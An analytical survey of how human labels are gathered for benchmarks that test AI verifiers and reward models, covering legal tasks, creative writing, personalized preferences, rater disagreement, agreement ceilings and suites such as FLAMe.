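Labels for whether a legal memo is persuasive or a short story is moving have to come from people's judgment, because no program or answer key can settle the question. A benchmark's scores on such work therefore depend on whom the researchers asked and how they asked.

### Lawyers with and without a rubric

Experts can score a response against a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached, or pick the better of two responses. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods on 30 tasks from BigLaw Bench, a set of legal assignments for which experts at the legal AI company Harvey wrote rubrics. One task is to identify which provisions of a contract a change of control would trigger, and another is to chart the harms that a witness alleges in a deposition.

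To compare the methods on outputs of known quality, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 do each task under a prompt that set analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, willingness to take a position, and nuance all to "excellent", "good" or "intermediate". They treated this order as the true ranking. As a check, they had GPT-5.4 compare outputs from neighboring levels. It chose the excellent output over the good one in 69 of 100 comparisons and the good one over the intermediate one in 67.

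Fifty-one practicing lawyers took part, with a median of ten years' experience. For each task, a lawyer received one output from each level and either scored all three with the rubric or compared every pair. The lawyers switched methods from one task to the next, so each used both methods but never on the same task. Yang and colleagues nevertheless wrote in their original abstract that the two kinds of judgment came from "the same experts on the same items".

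| | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Win rate of the higher-level output, lawyers | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Win rate of the higher-level output, GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 42.7% |
| Win rate of the higher-level output, Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.0% | 46.5% |
| Median time per evaluation, lawyers | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The win rate is the share of individual verdicts in which a rater preferred the output from the higher level or gave it more points, with a tie counting as half. The rank correlation compares the intended order of the three levels with a single ranking pooled from all the lawyers' verdicts on a task. It is 1 if the two orders match and −1 if they are reversed.

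Pooling verdicts makes the difference between the methods look larger than it is for a single verdict. About 17 lawyers compared each pair of levels on each task. If each is right 67% of the time, independently of the others, the majority is right about 93% of the time. In a talk transcribed in Snorkel AI's *JudgmentBench* (2026), Yang points out that even raters who are right 51% of the time would produce a perfect ranking if there were enough of them. The win rates, which differ by 12.7 points, better indicate how reliable one expert's verdict is.

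### Whether a prompt can define quality

The intended order reflects what the researchers asked Claude for, which may not match how good the outputs were. The higher-level output was also the longer one in 99.3% of the compared pairs, so a program that always picked the output with more words would score more than 30 points higher than the lawyers on this test.

Yang and colleagues later measured how much length had influenced the lawyers. Twelve of them returned to judge 300 pairs again. The excellent output was the same as before, but the other one was a new version, longer than the excellent output. The excellent output's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. If its greater length had helped it in the first round as much as its lesser length hurt it in the second, length accounts for

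(70.3 − 43.7) / 2 = 13.3 points

of the original 20.3-point advantage over chance, or about two thirds. The new versions may also have contained more useful analysis, so this doesn't prove that the lawyers were biased.

The speed of the comparisons is another reason for doubt. The published length ratios and word-count gaps imply that the three outputs for a typical task total roughly 4,800 words. Three comparisons at the median time take less than six minutes. To read everything in that time, a lawyer would have to read over 800 words a minute, more than three times as fast as most people read. Many of the lawyers were probably skimming, which still makes it easy to see which output is longer.

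Lawyers with 20 or more years of experience picked the higher-level output in only 55.7% of comparisons, while those with four to seven years picked it in 74.3%. The most senior group had only seven lawyers, so the gap may be partly chance. Senior lawyers may also give thoroughness less weight than it had in the prompt. That seems more likely than experience making lawyers worse at judging legal work, which the gap would suggest if the intended order were the true order of quality.

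If the intended order were the reference label, Claude Opus 4.8 would appear to judge legal work far better than practicing lawyers do, but it may only be better at recognizing what Claude writes when a prompt asks for excellence. The lawyers' own comparisons are safer labels because they at least record what lawyers prefer. GPT-5.4-mini agreed with those comparisons more than GPT-5.4 did, with a rank correlation of 0.61 versus 0.38. The smaller model's choices were also easier to predict from surface features such as word count and headings, so it may agree with the lawyers partly because the same features influence both.

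### The case for rubrics

Rubrics may have done badly because they measure something else. A BigLaw Bench rubric mostly rewards specific content, such as particular phrases from a deposition. When the researchers compared outputs from different levels on one criterion at a time, about three quarters of the comparisons were ties. Under such a rubric, a short memo that contains everything listed deserves the same score as a long one.

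Penalties for errors also worked against the intended order when GPT-5.4 was the rater. On average, excellent outputs earned 10.3 points and lost 3.0, while intermediate ones, which were shorter, earned 9.4 and lost 1.9, so the intermediate outputs came out slightly ahead. A client who wants a memo with few mistakes might agree with that order. When the lawyers were the raters, removing the penalties made little difference.

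Unlike a bare preference, a rubric also shows which criterion a response failed, so a developer knows what to fix and a second expert can check the decision. Yang and colleagues acknowledge these advantages and suggest that raters could use a rubric as a guide while comparing responses. Their results support using comparisons to rank models quickly by lawyers' overall impressions, but they are weaker evidence against rubrics for work in which one omission, such as a missed filing deadline, matters more than the overall impression.

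### Two ways to label creative writing

With fiction, even the experts' criteria are open to dispute. The two main benchmarks take their labels from very different people:

| | LitBench | WritingPreferenceBench |
|---|---|---|
| Texts | Stories that people posted on Reddit | Responses by 20 language models, in 51 categories of writing |
| Pairs | 2,480, in English | 1,200 in English, 600 in Chinese |
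| Source of the label | Readers' upvotes | 11 trained annotators |
| Minimum difference | 25% more upvotes | One point on a four-point scale, with two of three annotators agreeing on the direction |
| Faulty texts | No separate filter | An automatic screen removed about 15% of responses |
| Length | Equal numbers of longer and shorter winners | No "significant" disparity within a pair |

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) pairs stories from r/WritingPrompts, a forum where people post stories in response to short prompts, and counts the story with more votes as the winner. Older stories have had more time to collect votes, so *LitBench* kept a pair only if the winner had been posted later. The winner was longer in 65% of the remaining pairs, so *LitBench* also removed pairs until longer and shorter winners were balanced. A reward model trained on pairs without this balancing learned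 to pick the longer story in most cases.

They did not filter for correctness, and a story has few facts to get wrong. They read 50 pairs and found that bad grammar and incoherence did not generally explain why a story lost. The winners often had a twist or a good joke.

The best of ten general-purpose models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with the votes on 73% of the pairs. Reward models trained on 43,827 older pairs from the same forum reached 78%. Much of what they learned seems to be that forum's taste. On five other sets of writing comparisons, largely of edited text by language models, the best reward model scored 67% on one and between 47% and 54% on the other four.

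A test with new stories was only slightly more encouraging. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the reward model picked the best and the worst. Crowd workers preferred the story it rated best 56.4% of the time. The best and worst of 64 stories should be easy to tell apart, so this result is weak support for using the reward model to select fiction.

Upvotes also depend on things other than the writing, such as the author's reputation. An earlier version of *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) adds that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged. In three of the six prompts they tried for general-purpose models, the researchers asked which story would get more upvotes, not which was better. This wording is fair because a good critic could prefer the losing story and still know which one Reddit would choose. Li and colleagues still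 use the benchmark in *EnGRICH*, where they test verifiers on all 2,480 pairs, each in both orders.

### What trained annotators change

*Beyond Correctness* (2025), which introduced WritingPreferenceBench, criticizes LitBench for treating upvotes as a measure of quality. WritingPreferenceBench's annotators passed a qualification test and then trained for eight hours. They scored each response separately, from 0 for an elementary or off-topic text to 3 for one creative enough to publish, and the preference pairs come from differences between these scores. The annotators gave each response one overall score, whereas the legal rubrics give points for specific content.

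The aim was to leave only differences in creativity, style and emotional effect between the paired texts. The filter for grammar, facts and ignored instructions serves that aim, but the control for length looks incomplete. If the texts in each pair were about equally long, the lengths of chosen and rejected texts would vary by about the same amount, but in the English set the standard deviation is 1,802 for chosen texts and 593 for rejected ones. *Beyond Correctness* attributes this to creative work varying in length while mediocre work follows a formula. Even if that is true, a verifier could use unusual length as a clue.

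Four reward models that output only a score averaged 52.7% on this benchmark, and 14 general-purpose models averaged 53.9%, both close to chance. RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, a reward model that writes out its reasoning first, scored 81.8% on the English pairs. The paper presents that score as the result for reasoning reward models in general, but the three reasoning models averaged 64.6% over both languages, and one of them scored 50.3% in Chinese. Fein and colleagues found the opposite effect on LitBench, where training a reward model to reason before its verdict lowered its accuracy from 78% to 72%. The evidence that reasoning helps a verifier judge creative writing therefore comes from one unusually accurate model.

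The paper also reports scores that vary widely between genres, with one reward model scoring only 18.2% on Chinese poetry. That is two correct verdicts out of eleven, and nearly all the other scores for Chinese poetry also fit a group of eleven pairs. Such wide variation is expected with so few pairs. In English, two unrelated reward models have identical scores in seven of the eight genres, so at least one of the rows is probably a copying error.

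Other researchers have nevertheless adopted the pairs. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) includes 263 of them in its own test set.

### Probing a model's hidden states

A language model might internally represent how good a piece of writing is even if its verdicts don't reflect it. Researchers can look for this representation by training a probe, a simple linear classifier that takes the model's hidden states as input. Hidden states are the lists of numbers the model computes at each layer as it processes a text.

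*JudgeBreak* (2026) compares probes with ordinary verifiers in 95 settings covering creative writing, summaries, safety, ten languages and 33 genres. Probes on Qwen3-32B picked the better text 78.1% of the time on average, while the best reward model or zero-shot GPT-5.4 verifier (one prompted without examples) averaged 70.1%. Choosing the right layer added about eight points on average.

The comparison gives the probes an advantage, because they learn from labeled examples, while a zero-shot verifier gets none. LitBench showed a similar advantage for reward models trained on votes from the same forum. Optimizing GPT-5.4's prompt automatically narrowed the gap on some tasks. The probes had the best result in only 43 of the 95 settings, so their higher average comes partly from large wins in a few areas.

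The largest gap was on creative writing that experts had rated on 14 dimensions. The probes were right 96% of the time, and the reward models only 11–15%. Scores this far below chance mean that the reward models could tell the texts apart but consistently gave higher scores to the ones that the experts rated lower. This may be because people wrote the better texts and language models the worse ones, as in RewardBench's mathematics pairs. A probe could then succeed just by detecting whether a person or a model wrote the text, and a reward model trained to favor typical chatbot prose would nearly always choose wrongly. In that case, both scores would be weak evidence of how well the probes and reward models judge two stories by writers of the same kind.

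Probes can't help when the labels are inconsistent. On data where annotators disagreed about quality, every method stayed close to chance, and none scored above 57% on two such sets.

### One user's criteria

Votes and expert panels combine many people's preferences, but a chatbot usually answers one person at a time. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) labels responses by a single user's criteria. It takes 2,830 questions from LaMP-QA, a set of personal questions that comes with each user's earlier posts and a list of what the user wanted from the answer. Gemini 3 Flash wrote two responses to each question, a chosen one that followed the user's criteria, which the model was given, and a rejected one that deliberately avoided them.

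In one item, a user has a problem at work, and one criterion is communication with the supervisor. The chosen response recommends a structured conversation with the supervisor, while the rejected one gives technical advice.

The users never saw these responses. Five annotators rated how well each response met the criteria on a scale from 1 to 5, giving the chosen responses about 4.9 and the rejected ones about 1.5. Once the criteria are fixed, deciding which response meets them is more an objective check than a matter of taste. Gemini 3 Flash got 98–99% of the pairs right when given the criteria.

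In the main test, however, verifiers are given neither the criteria nor the user's history, so they have to infer what the user wants from the question alone. The best of them, again Gemini 3 Flash, scores 72–76%. This is well above chance because many of the criteria are things most people would want. The annotators also rated the rejected responses 0.4 to 0.7 points lower for general helpfulness, a difference that a verifier could detect without considering the user. Giving the reward models the raw history lowered their scores, but the scores recovered when a separate model first turned the history into a list of likely criteria.

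Ma and colleagues have thin evidence for calling accuracy on their benchmark a "faithful predictor" of what a reward model does in practice. They used six reward models to choose the best of 16 responses and to train a small model with PPO. The Spearman correlation with benchmark scores was 0.257 for selection and 0.371 for training. With only six models, Fisher's transformation gives a rough 95% interval of −0.63 to 0.91 for the higher figure. The researchers argue that their rankings are robust because each reward model judged about 1,000 pairs in every domain, but this makes each model's accuracy more certain without adding to the six models from which the correlation is calculated.

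One exception in the rankings was InternLM2-1.8B-Reward, which had the lowest benchmark score of the six reward models but came second in both selection and training. A developer who used the benchmark to discard the worst model would have discarded one of the two best. The two older personalized benchmarks did even worse, with correlations between 0.03 and 0.14, but six models are too few for differences this small to be meaningful.

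### Labels from people and from GPT-4o

Personal judgment is expensive to collect, so developers often use a strong model to label preferences instead. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested this substitution in *CHEEMS* using CheemsBench, a benchmark for Chinese reward models with 2,492 prompts and five responses to each. About half of the prompts come from public datasets and half from real users.

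Annotators ranked the responses three at a time, in five overlapping groups, and different people ranked different groups. Their rankings sometimes formed a circle, with A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. An algorithm merged such responses into a tie and repeated this until no circles remained. The researchers then split the resulting partial ranking into 17,600 pairs.

They also had GPT-4o label the same items. To see which labels were more useful, they had 26 reward models choose the best of 32 responses on three tasks. People judged the responses on one task, and GPT-4o judged them on the other two. Scores based on the human labels correlated more strongly with the results on all three tasks, including those GPT-4o judged, so the result can't be explained by people simply agreeing with other people.

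Twenty-six reward models give a more precise correlation than the nine used for PPE, but the uncertainty is still large. A correlation of 0.7, for example, would have a 95% confidence interval of 0.43 to 0.86. The GPT-4o labels also come from a single 2024 model, and a newer one might do better.

A training experiment supports the same conclusion. Wen and colleagues trained one reward model on 37,618 human comparisons and another on 332,370 comparisons labeled by GPT-4o. The model trained on human comparisons scored higher on CheemsBench, as expected, since that benchmark also uses human labels. It also scored higher on the English RewardBench, 89.7% to 82.2%, despite training on about a ninth as many comparisons.

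Length may be part of the reason. Chosen responses averaged 458 characters and rejected ones 394 in the data that GPT-4o labeled, compared with 440 and 433 in the human-labeled data. Balancing the lengths in GPT-4o's data raised the RewardBench score to 86.5%. Filtering out inconsistent GPT-4o labels with a reward model trained on the human labels raised it to 90.9%, slightly above the score from human labels alone. A small set of human judgments can therefore make a much larger set of model labels more useful.

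## Items on which human raters disagree

Competent people often prefer different responses, and careful annotation can't remove that disagreement. Most benchmarks still store one label per item. If 60 of 100 raters prefer response A and 40 prefer response B, the label is "A", the same as if all 100 had preferred A.

If three of five raters prefer answer A and two prefer B, the majority label is A. That label doesn't show whether a verifier that picks B made a clear error or agreed with two of the five raters. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reviews a growing literature which argues that reducing repeated judgments to one majority label can discard meaningful information.

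Few benchmarks ask 100 people, so the majority can also depend on chance. If three random raters judge this item, there is a 35% chance that most of them will prefer B. *Human-Residual Steering* (Lyu, Do and Pergola, 2026) cites a real example, ChaosNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. When 100 people labeled each item, the majority differed from the original label on 25% of the items from one source and 32% of those from another. The items were not a random sample, so the rate for the full sources is probably lower.

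### How disagreement limits a verifier's score

On the 60–40 item, two random raters agree with probability

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52

If 60% of raters prefer response A to response B, a verifier that picks A matches a random rater's vote 60% of the time. No verifier can do better without information about the rater, so the 40% of votes it fails to match are not evidence that it judges poorly.

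For a whole benchmark, the ceiling depends on how the disagreement is spread over the items. Let a be the rate at which two random raters agree. If every item splits in the same proportion, the best possible score against single votes is

(1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

If some items are unanimous and the rest are even splits, the best possible score is a. For every other pattern, the best possible score is between these two values.

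Disagreement between raters limits how well a verifier can score on the preference half of PPE, where the best verifier of 2024 matched 68.6% of the votes. Each pair there has a single vote from one Arena visitor, so PPE's data can't be used to measure how often two visitors would agree. The nearest evidence is the earlier comparison in which visitors agreed with experts 72% to 83% of the time. If two visitors agree 72% of the time, the highest possible score is between 72% and 83%, and disagreement accounts for 17 to 28 of the 31 points between the best verifier and a perfect score. If they agree 83% of the time, it accounts for only 9 to 17 points.

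The lower figure is probably more accurate, because many of PPE's pairs are more evenly matched than those in that comparison. The best verifier may therefore have been anywhere from 3 to 15 points below the ceiling. A second vote on a few hundred of the pairs would narrow this range considerably.

### What each remedy measures

Benchmark builders have several ways to deal with a split vote, and each one rewards a different ability.

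| Treatment | What a verifier needs to do | What the score leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Predict the most common choice | Whether the vote was 51–49 or unanimous |
| Discarding disputed items | Agree with people where they agree with each other | How the verifier handles contested requests |
| Keeping the distribution | Predict what share of raters makes each choice | Whether the raters had good reasons |
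| Allowing ties | Recognize when neither response is clearly better | Whether "tie" means equal quality or indecision |
| Accepting several answers | Avoid the unacceptable ones | Preferences among the acceptable ones |

A majority vote is reasonable if the verifier must make one choice for everybody. But it needs enough raters, and a wrong verdict on an item that split raters almost evenly lowers the verifier's score as much as one on a unanimous item.

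Discarding disputed items, as ProcessBench does, works better for objective labels than for subjective ones. When experts disagree about a proof, at least one of them is usually wrong, but disagreement about a story may accurately reflect divided opinion among readers. The filter also keeps some disputed items. If 60% of raters prefer A and 40% prefer B, three raters chosen at random will all agree 28% of the time, and in almost a quarter of those cases they will all choose B.

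Scoring verifiers against the full distribution of raters' choices can distinguish verifiers that score the same against the majority label. Suppose 60% of raters choose A, and one verifier gives A a probability of 95% while another gives it 60%. Both pick A, so both get full marks against the majority label. Cross-entropy, one of the measures that *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) lists for this purpose, averages −ln(probability) over the raters' choices, so lower is better. The first verifier scores 1.23 and the second 0.67. Estimating the distribution precisely is expensive because it takes many raters. The 60% share has a standard error of 22 points with five raters and 5 points with 100.

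Much of the disagreement between human raters is about whether either answer is better. For *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five people compared 120 pairs of answers. In 63% of their disagreements, one person called a tie and the other preferred one answer. When both preferred one answer, they agreed well, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.68. The researchers scored each verifier against all 600 individual verdicts, so even a perfect verifier would score below 100%.

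A verifier's agreement with human raters looks much higher when ties are left out. In *ReFigBench* (2026), which tests how well models rebuild scientific figures as editable slides, a verifier matched 72.4% of the human verdicts that named a winner. About 30% of all verdicts were ties. With these included, agreement was 51% to 53%, depending on how close two scores had to be to count as a tie.

A benchmark can accept several answers when a question has several right ones, as the Ties domain of RewardBench 2 does. It can also accept more than one verdict on the same item.

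### When one rater accepts more than one verdict

In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) write that even a single rater may find two verdicts reasonable, because the instructions are vague or the item lacks context. They call this rating indeterminacy. Most rating tasks force the rater to pick one verdict, so the data don't record the other.

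For example, suppose that 40% of raters call a comment toxic and 60% call it harmless. Each rater might accept only the label they chose. But the same split would result if 25% accepted only "toxic", 45% accepted only "harmless", and 30% found both reasonable and divided evenly when forced to choose. In the second case, 55% of raters consider "toxic" reasonable, so a moderator who removes every comment that at least half of raters could reasonably call toxic would remove this one.

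Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices can't distinguish such cases unless the task tells raters what to do when several verdicts seem reasonable, for instance by choosing "maybe". Otherwise, they propose asking each rater for a response set, meaning every verdict the rater considers reasonable. The verifier's user can then decide how to treat unclear cases. A moderator might remove them, while a researcher measuring how often a model is toxic might not count them.

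The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* tests nine commercial models as verifiers on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. Verifiers chosen for their agreement with forced human labels, where raters must pick one answer, performed up to 31% worse than verifiers chosen using response sets, which include every answer a rater considers reasonable. The researchers measured performance on two practical uses, filtering content and estimating how common a property is among a model's outputs.

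In the toxicity task of an earlier version, which compared eight verifiers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first by agreement with forced labels and Mistral Small ranked seventh. When the researchers instead compared filtering decisions, Mistral Small came first, and Claude's consistency with human decisions was 30% worse. The rankings changed because verifiers resolve unclear cases differently. The researchers asked each verifier, ten times per item, both to choose a single verdict and to give every verdict it would accept. On the fluency of summaries, when one verifier chose a negative verdict, it also accepted a positive one about 10% of the time, while another did so 53% of the time.

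The human side of the experiment is weaker because the existing datasets contain only forced choices. Guerdan and colleagues had to assume how often people who gave a negative verdict would also have accepted a positive one, and they tried a range of rates taken from the verifiers. When they assumed a low rate, the best ordinary measure was almost as good as response sets for choosing a verifier. That measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the human distribution of forced votes to the verifier's. Response sets were much better only at rates of about 20 to 30%. On some tasks, forced labels were enough to choose the right verifier anyway.

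The theorem therefore holds, but how much is lost in practice depends on a number that nobody had measured in people. Measuring it takes fairly little data, since 100 items with both kinds of rating were enough to recover most of the benefit in the simulations.

### Similar observations, different priorities

Verifiers also disagree with each other on subjective items. Cao and colleagues ask whether verifiers see different qualities in the responses or weigh the same qualities differently. Their main analysis excludes two of the 21 verifiers because their verdicts on attributes, such as which response was clearer or more detailed, often changed with the order of the responses. When two of the remaining 19 preferred different responses overall, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons, compared with 91.9% when they preferred the same response.

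In one item, the 19 verifiers split 8 to 11 over which of two home workout plans was better. All 19 rated the second plan more specific, and the 18 whose insight ratings didn't change with the order of the plans all rated the first more insightful. A benchmark with one correct label for this item would mark either 8 or 11 verifiers wrong, even though they described the plans in the same way.

The researchers estimated how much weight each verifier gives the 87 attributes by fitting a logistic regression that predicts its overall choices from its verdicts on those attributes. The weights were nearly the same when the researchers refitted the regression on different halves of the data, but they differed a lot between verifiers. Gemma-3-27B, for example, gave empathy more weight than correctness.

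Priorities probably explain only part of the disagreement. The 85.9% includes only comparisons in which both verifiers gave the same answer in both orders, which removes many of the cases where they were unsure. It also averages over many attributes that are easy to see. Agreement was much lower on some attributes that ought to matter most to the verdict, including factual accuracy, correctness of the final answer (66%) and quality of the strategy (68%). The evidence from people is weaker still, because it covers only 21 hand-picked items. On those items, seven raters agreed on 92.8% of attribute comparisons and 57.6% of overall choices.

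Cao and colleagues then kept every verifier's attribute verdicts and learned new weights for them from a dataset's reference labels. Average agreement with held-out labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 verifiers improved. With 256 labels per dataset, the method beat fine-tuning on all four models compared, although fine-tuning on all the training data did better on three of them.

A verifier can therefore score low on a preference benchmark partly because it weights the qualities of a response differently than the benchmark does, a mismatch that a few hundred labels would fix. These weights also vary between benchmarks. More verbose responses tended to win in Nectar, a preference dataset, and to lose in the best-of-K part of PPE.

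### Whether verifiers can predict disagreement

A verifier could be useful on contested items if it could identify them. Some evidence suggests that models can do this. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), models answered questions about court opinions that three people had also answered, with "hard to say" as an option. The models chose "hard to say" more often when the three people agreed less. *Beyond Hard Labels* cites another 2026 study, which found that the spread of models' labels only partly matched the spread of people's.

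The probabilities that small open models assign to ratings are a poor match for the shares of people who gave those ratings. Lyu and colleagues compared the two on 14 sets of human judgments using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 0.83 for distributions with no overlap. If 60% of raters choose A and 40% choose B, a verifier that is certain of A is at a distance of 0.40. Qwen2.5-7B's average distance across the human judgments was larger, at 0.565.

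Several methods try to close this gap. Steindl, Voskarides and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Alignment of LLM-Judges to Human Judgment Distribution*, adjust a finished verifier's output toward the spread of human ratings. *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025) instead trains the verifier on that spread. Lyu and colleagues leave the model's weights alone and learn a correction to its hidden states. They compared their method with versions of the others:

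| Method, applied to Qwen2.5-7B | Average distance from human ratings |
|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0.565 |
| Steindl and colleagues' adjustment, better variant | 0.396 |
| Dirichlet calibration, a standard remapping of probabilities | 0.377 |
| Lyu and colleagues' correction | 0.352 |
| Fine-tuning on distributions | 0.338 |
| Correction computed from the test item's own human ratings | 0.179 |

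The last row is a diagnostic, since nobody would need a verifier for an item that people had already rated. It shows how much improvement is possible. Dirichlet calibration uses only the verifier's output, not the item, and still achieves about half of that improvement. More elaborate methods add little, which suggests that the methods mostly learn how spread out human ratings usually are and remain bad at predicting which items people will disagree on.

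All four models in the study have between 7 and 14 billion parameters and date from 2024, so a current frontier model may do better. The human distributions are also uncertain where only a few people rated each item. On ChaosNLI, with 100 raters, the uncorrected distance was 0.371 and the corrected distance was 0.198.

### The claim of human-level agreement

The best-known evidence that verifiers judge as well as people comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which compared GPT-4's verdicts on answers to the MT-Bench chat questions with those of human experts. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the experts on 85% of comparisons, while the experts agreed with each other on 81%.

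A verifier can agree with a human rater more often than raters agree with each other, as on the 60–40 item. If experts agree 81% of the time, a verifier's highest possible agreement with a single expert is between 81% and 89%. GPT-4's 85% was therefore a strong result, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 judged better than the experts or had no room to improve. Many later papers still treat agreement between people as the limit. *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026) calls it "the ceiling" and finds that a verifier of meeting summaries reaches it for completeness but not for conciseness or faithfulness.

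The comparison becomes unfair when researchers score the verifier against a majority and people against each other. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.51 between a verifier and the majority of up to four annotators, and 0.41 among the annotators themselves, and calls the verifier "a faithful stand-in". On the 60–40 item, a randomly chosen person would also agree more often with the true majority (60% of the time) than with another individual (52%). A fair test would leave out one person at a time and compare both that person and the verifier with the majority of the rest.

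Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior*, go further for conversations about emotional support. They describe an ensemble of five verifiers as "at or above the human inter-rater ceiling", with a correlation of 0.84 compared with 0.45 for people. The 0.84 measures agreement among verifiers, and averaging five raters of any kind reduces noise. If two people correlate at 0.45, the standard Spearman–Brown formula gives a panel of five people a reliability of

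5 × 0.45 / (1 + 4 × 0.45) = 0.80

The scores had a correlation of about 0.40 with ratings from people in real support conversations. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) likewise found that models agreed with each other more than with people on both of its multilingual test sets. Agreement among verifiers is therefore poor evidence that they apply the same standards as people.

### Chance-corrected agreement

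The main challenge to the MT-Bench result comes from *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), which tested 21 verifiers on MT-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench. On MT-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people 84.9% of the time, but its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.51. For all 21 verifiers, kappa was 34 to 41 points lower than raw agreement. The paper concludes that raw agreement greatly overstates how well verifiers discriminate.

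Chance explains less than half of the gap between raw agreement and kappa. With two equally common labels, 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties, which the raw figure excludes and the kappa seems to include. Balanced labels also lower chance agreement, although Norman and colleagues say that they raise it in MT-Bench. Two raters choosing at random agree 50% of the time on two equally common labels and 33% of the time on three.

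A low kappa also doesn't refute the claim that verifiers match people, because kappa between two people would fall for the same reasons. Kappa can be low even when raters agree on nearly every item. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three annotators checked whether legal arguments contained certain steps. They agreed 97% of the time, but their kappa was 0.14 because almost all their answers fell into one category.

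On JudgeBench, whose labels come from known answers, the 21 verifiers have kappas from 0.27 to 0.88. On MT-Bench, their kappas range only from 0.38 to 0.51. Llama 3.3 70B ranks fifth on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench. Human disagreement could explain this pattern if it limits how high any verifier can score on MT-Bench, since strong verifiers would then have little room to score higher than weaker ones. MT-Bench may still show that a verifier is adequate for ordinary chat, but it can hardly show which of two good verifiers is better.

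### Repeated runs and rating scales

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) found in *Rating Roulette* that verifiers' scores also vary when they judge the same text again. Norman and colleagues cite earlier work in which verifiers repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, the setting with the least randomness, but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1.

A verifier can give stable verdicts that are biased or that correlate weakly with human scores. In Norman and colleagues' tests, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a test–retest reliability above 0.95, but their choices depended heavily on the order of the responses. Qwen favored one position in about 69% of its verdicts, whereas an unbiased verifier would choose each position half the time. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), two small models each scored 300 answers three times. They gave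 the same score all three times for 97% and 92% of the answers, but their correlations with average human scores were 0.28 and 0.34.

Human disagreement can't explain Tiwari's result, because the nine annotators' scores had an average pairwise correlation of 0.97, which is remarkably high for independent ratings from 0 to 100. The answers came from GPT-2, a very weak model, so many may have been obviously bad. The result is weak evidence of how larger verifiers judge good answers.

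The rating scale also affects how closely models agree with people. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six models rate 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Raters could use fractions, so a longer scale did not allow finer distinctions, but models and people still agreed most on the 0–5 scale and least on the 0–10 scale. Models were also less consistent across scales on MT-Bench and summary quality than on tasks with clearer criteria.

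The best scale differed between benchmarks, and each benchmark contributed only 25 items to the human comparison, so the study doesn't show that 0–5 is best in general. Its results do mean that two papers can report different levels of human agreement for the same verifier because one used scores out of 5 and the other used scores out of 10.

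## Suites that combine the tasks: FLAMe and FARE

Developers sometimes want one verifier for summaries, proofs and chat answers, and they test it on a pool of existing benchmarks. The meaning of "general-purpose" depends on which benchmarks they choose. Google's pool for FLAMe in 2024 and Salesforce's main pool for FARE in 2025 share no benchmarks. Kwok and colleagues also call their verifier general-purpose, but they test it on coding, robotics and medical tasks.

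### FLAMe's twelve benchmarks

*Foundational Autoraters* (Vu, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) introduces FLAMe, a family of three verifiers built from PaLM 2, a Google model with 24 billion parameters. The researchers trained FLAMe on 5.3 million human judgments from earlier research, which they rewrote as 102 tasks in one text format. Their test suite has 12 benchmarks with 53 tasks, and they sampled at most 256 items per task except in RewardBench.

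| Task form | Benchmarks | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Support by a document | LLM-AggreFact | Human annotators |
| Preference pairs with a clear reason for the label | RewardBench | Existing test sets, with several kinds of label |
| Other preference pairs | HHH (helpful, honest and harmless answers), AlpacaFarm (instructions), LFQAEval (long answers), LitTrans (literary translations), CoPoet (poems), RankGen and ContrSearch (continuations of a text) | Mostly people's preferences |
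| Judgments of paraphrases | Dipper | People's judgments |
| Ratings | HelpSteer (five qualities of an answer), SummFeedback (summaries) | Human ratings |

On 8 of the 12 benchmarks, at least one version of FLAMe beat all six rival models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, but no single version did so on more than six benchmarks. Some leads are tiny. The CoPoet scores are consistent with a test set of 153 pairs, which would put FLAMe ahead of GPT-4 by one pair. On AlpacaFarm, every model scored between 49% and 59%, so the benchmark hardly separates them.

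FLAMe's lead over GPT-4 on RewardBench may come partly from its training data, which included pairs from PRM800K in which a person wrote the correct solution and a model wrote the faulty one. RewardBench's mathematics pairs have the same form. The best version of FLAMe scored 87.8 and GPT-4 scored 85.9, but without the Reasoning category, which contains the mathematics pairs, they average 85.8 and 85.6.

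Vu and colleagues also found that the chosen response is longer in 79% of RewardBench's Chat pairs but in only 6.5% of its mathematics pairs. By their figures, a rule that picks the longer response in Chat and the shorter one everywhere else would score about 72, compared with 64.5 for GPT-3.5. In early experiments, RewardBench scores correlated only weakly with scores on the other test tasks. The researchers had hoped to tune one version of FLAMe on a substitute for RewardBench, but they tuned it on RewardBench itself.

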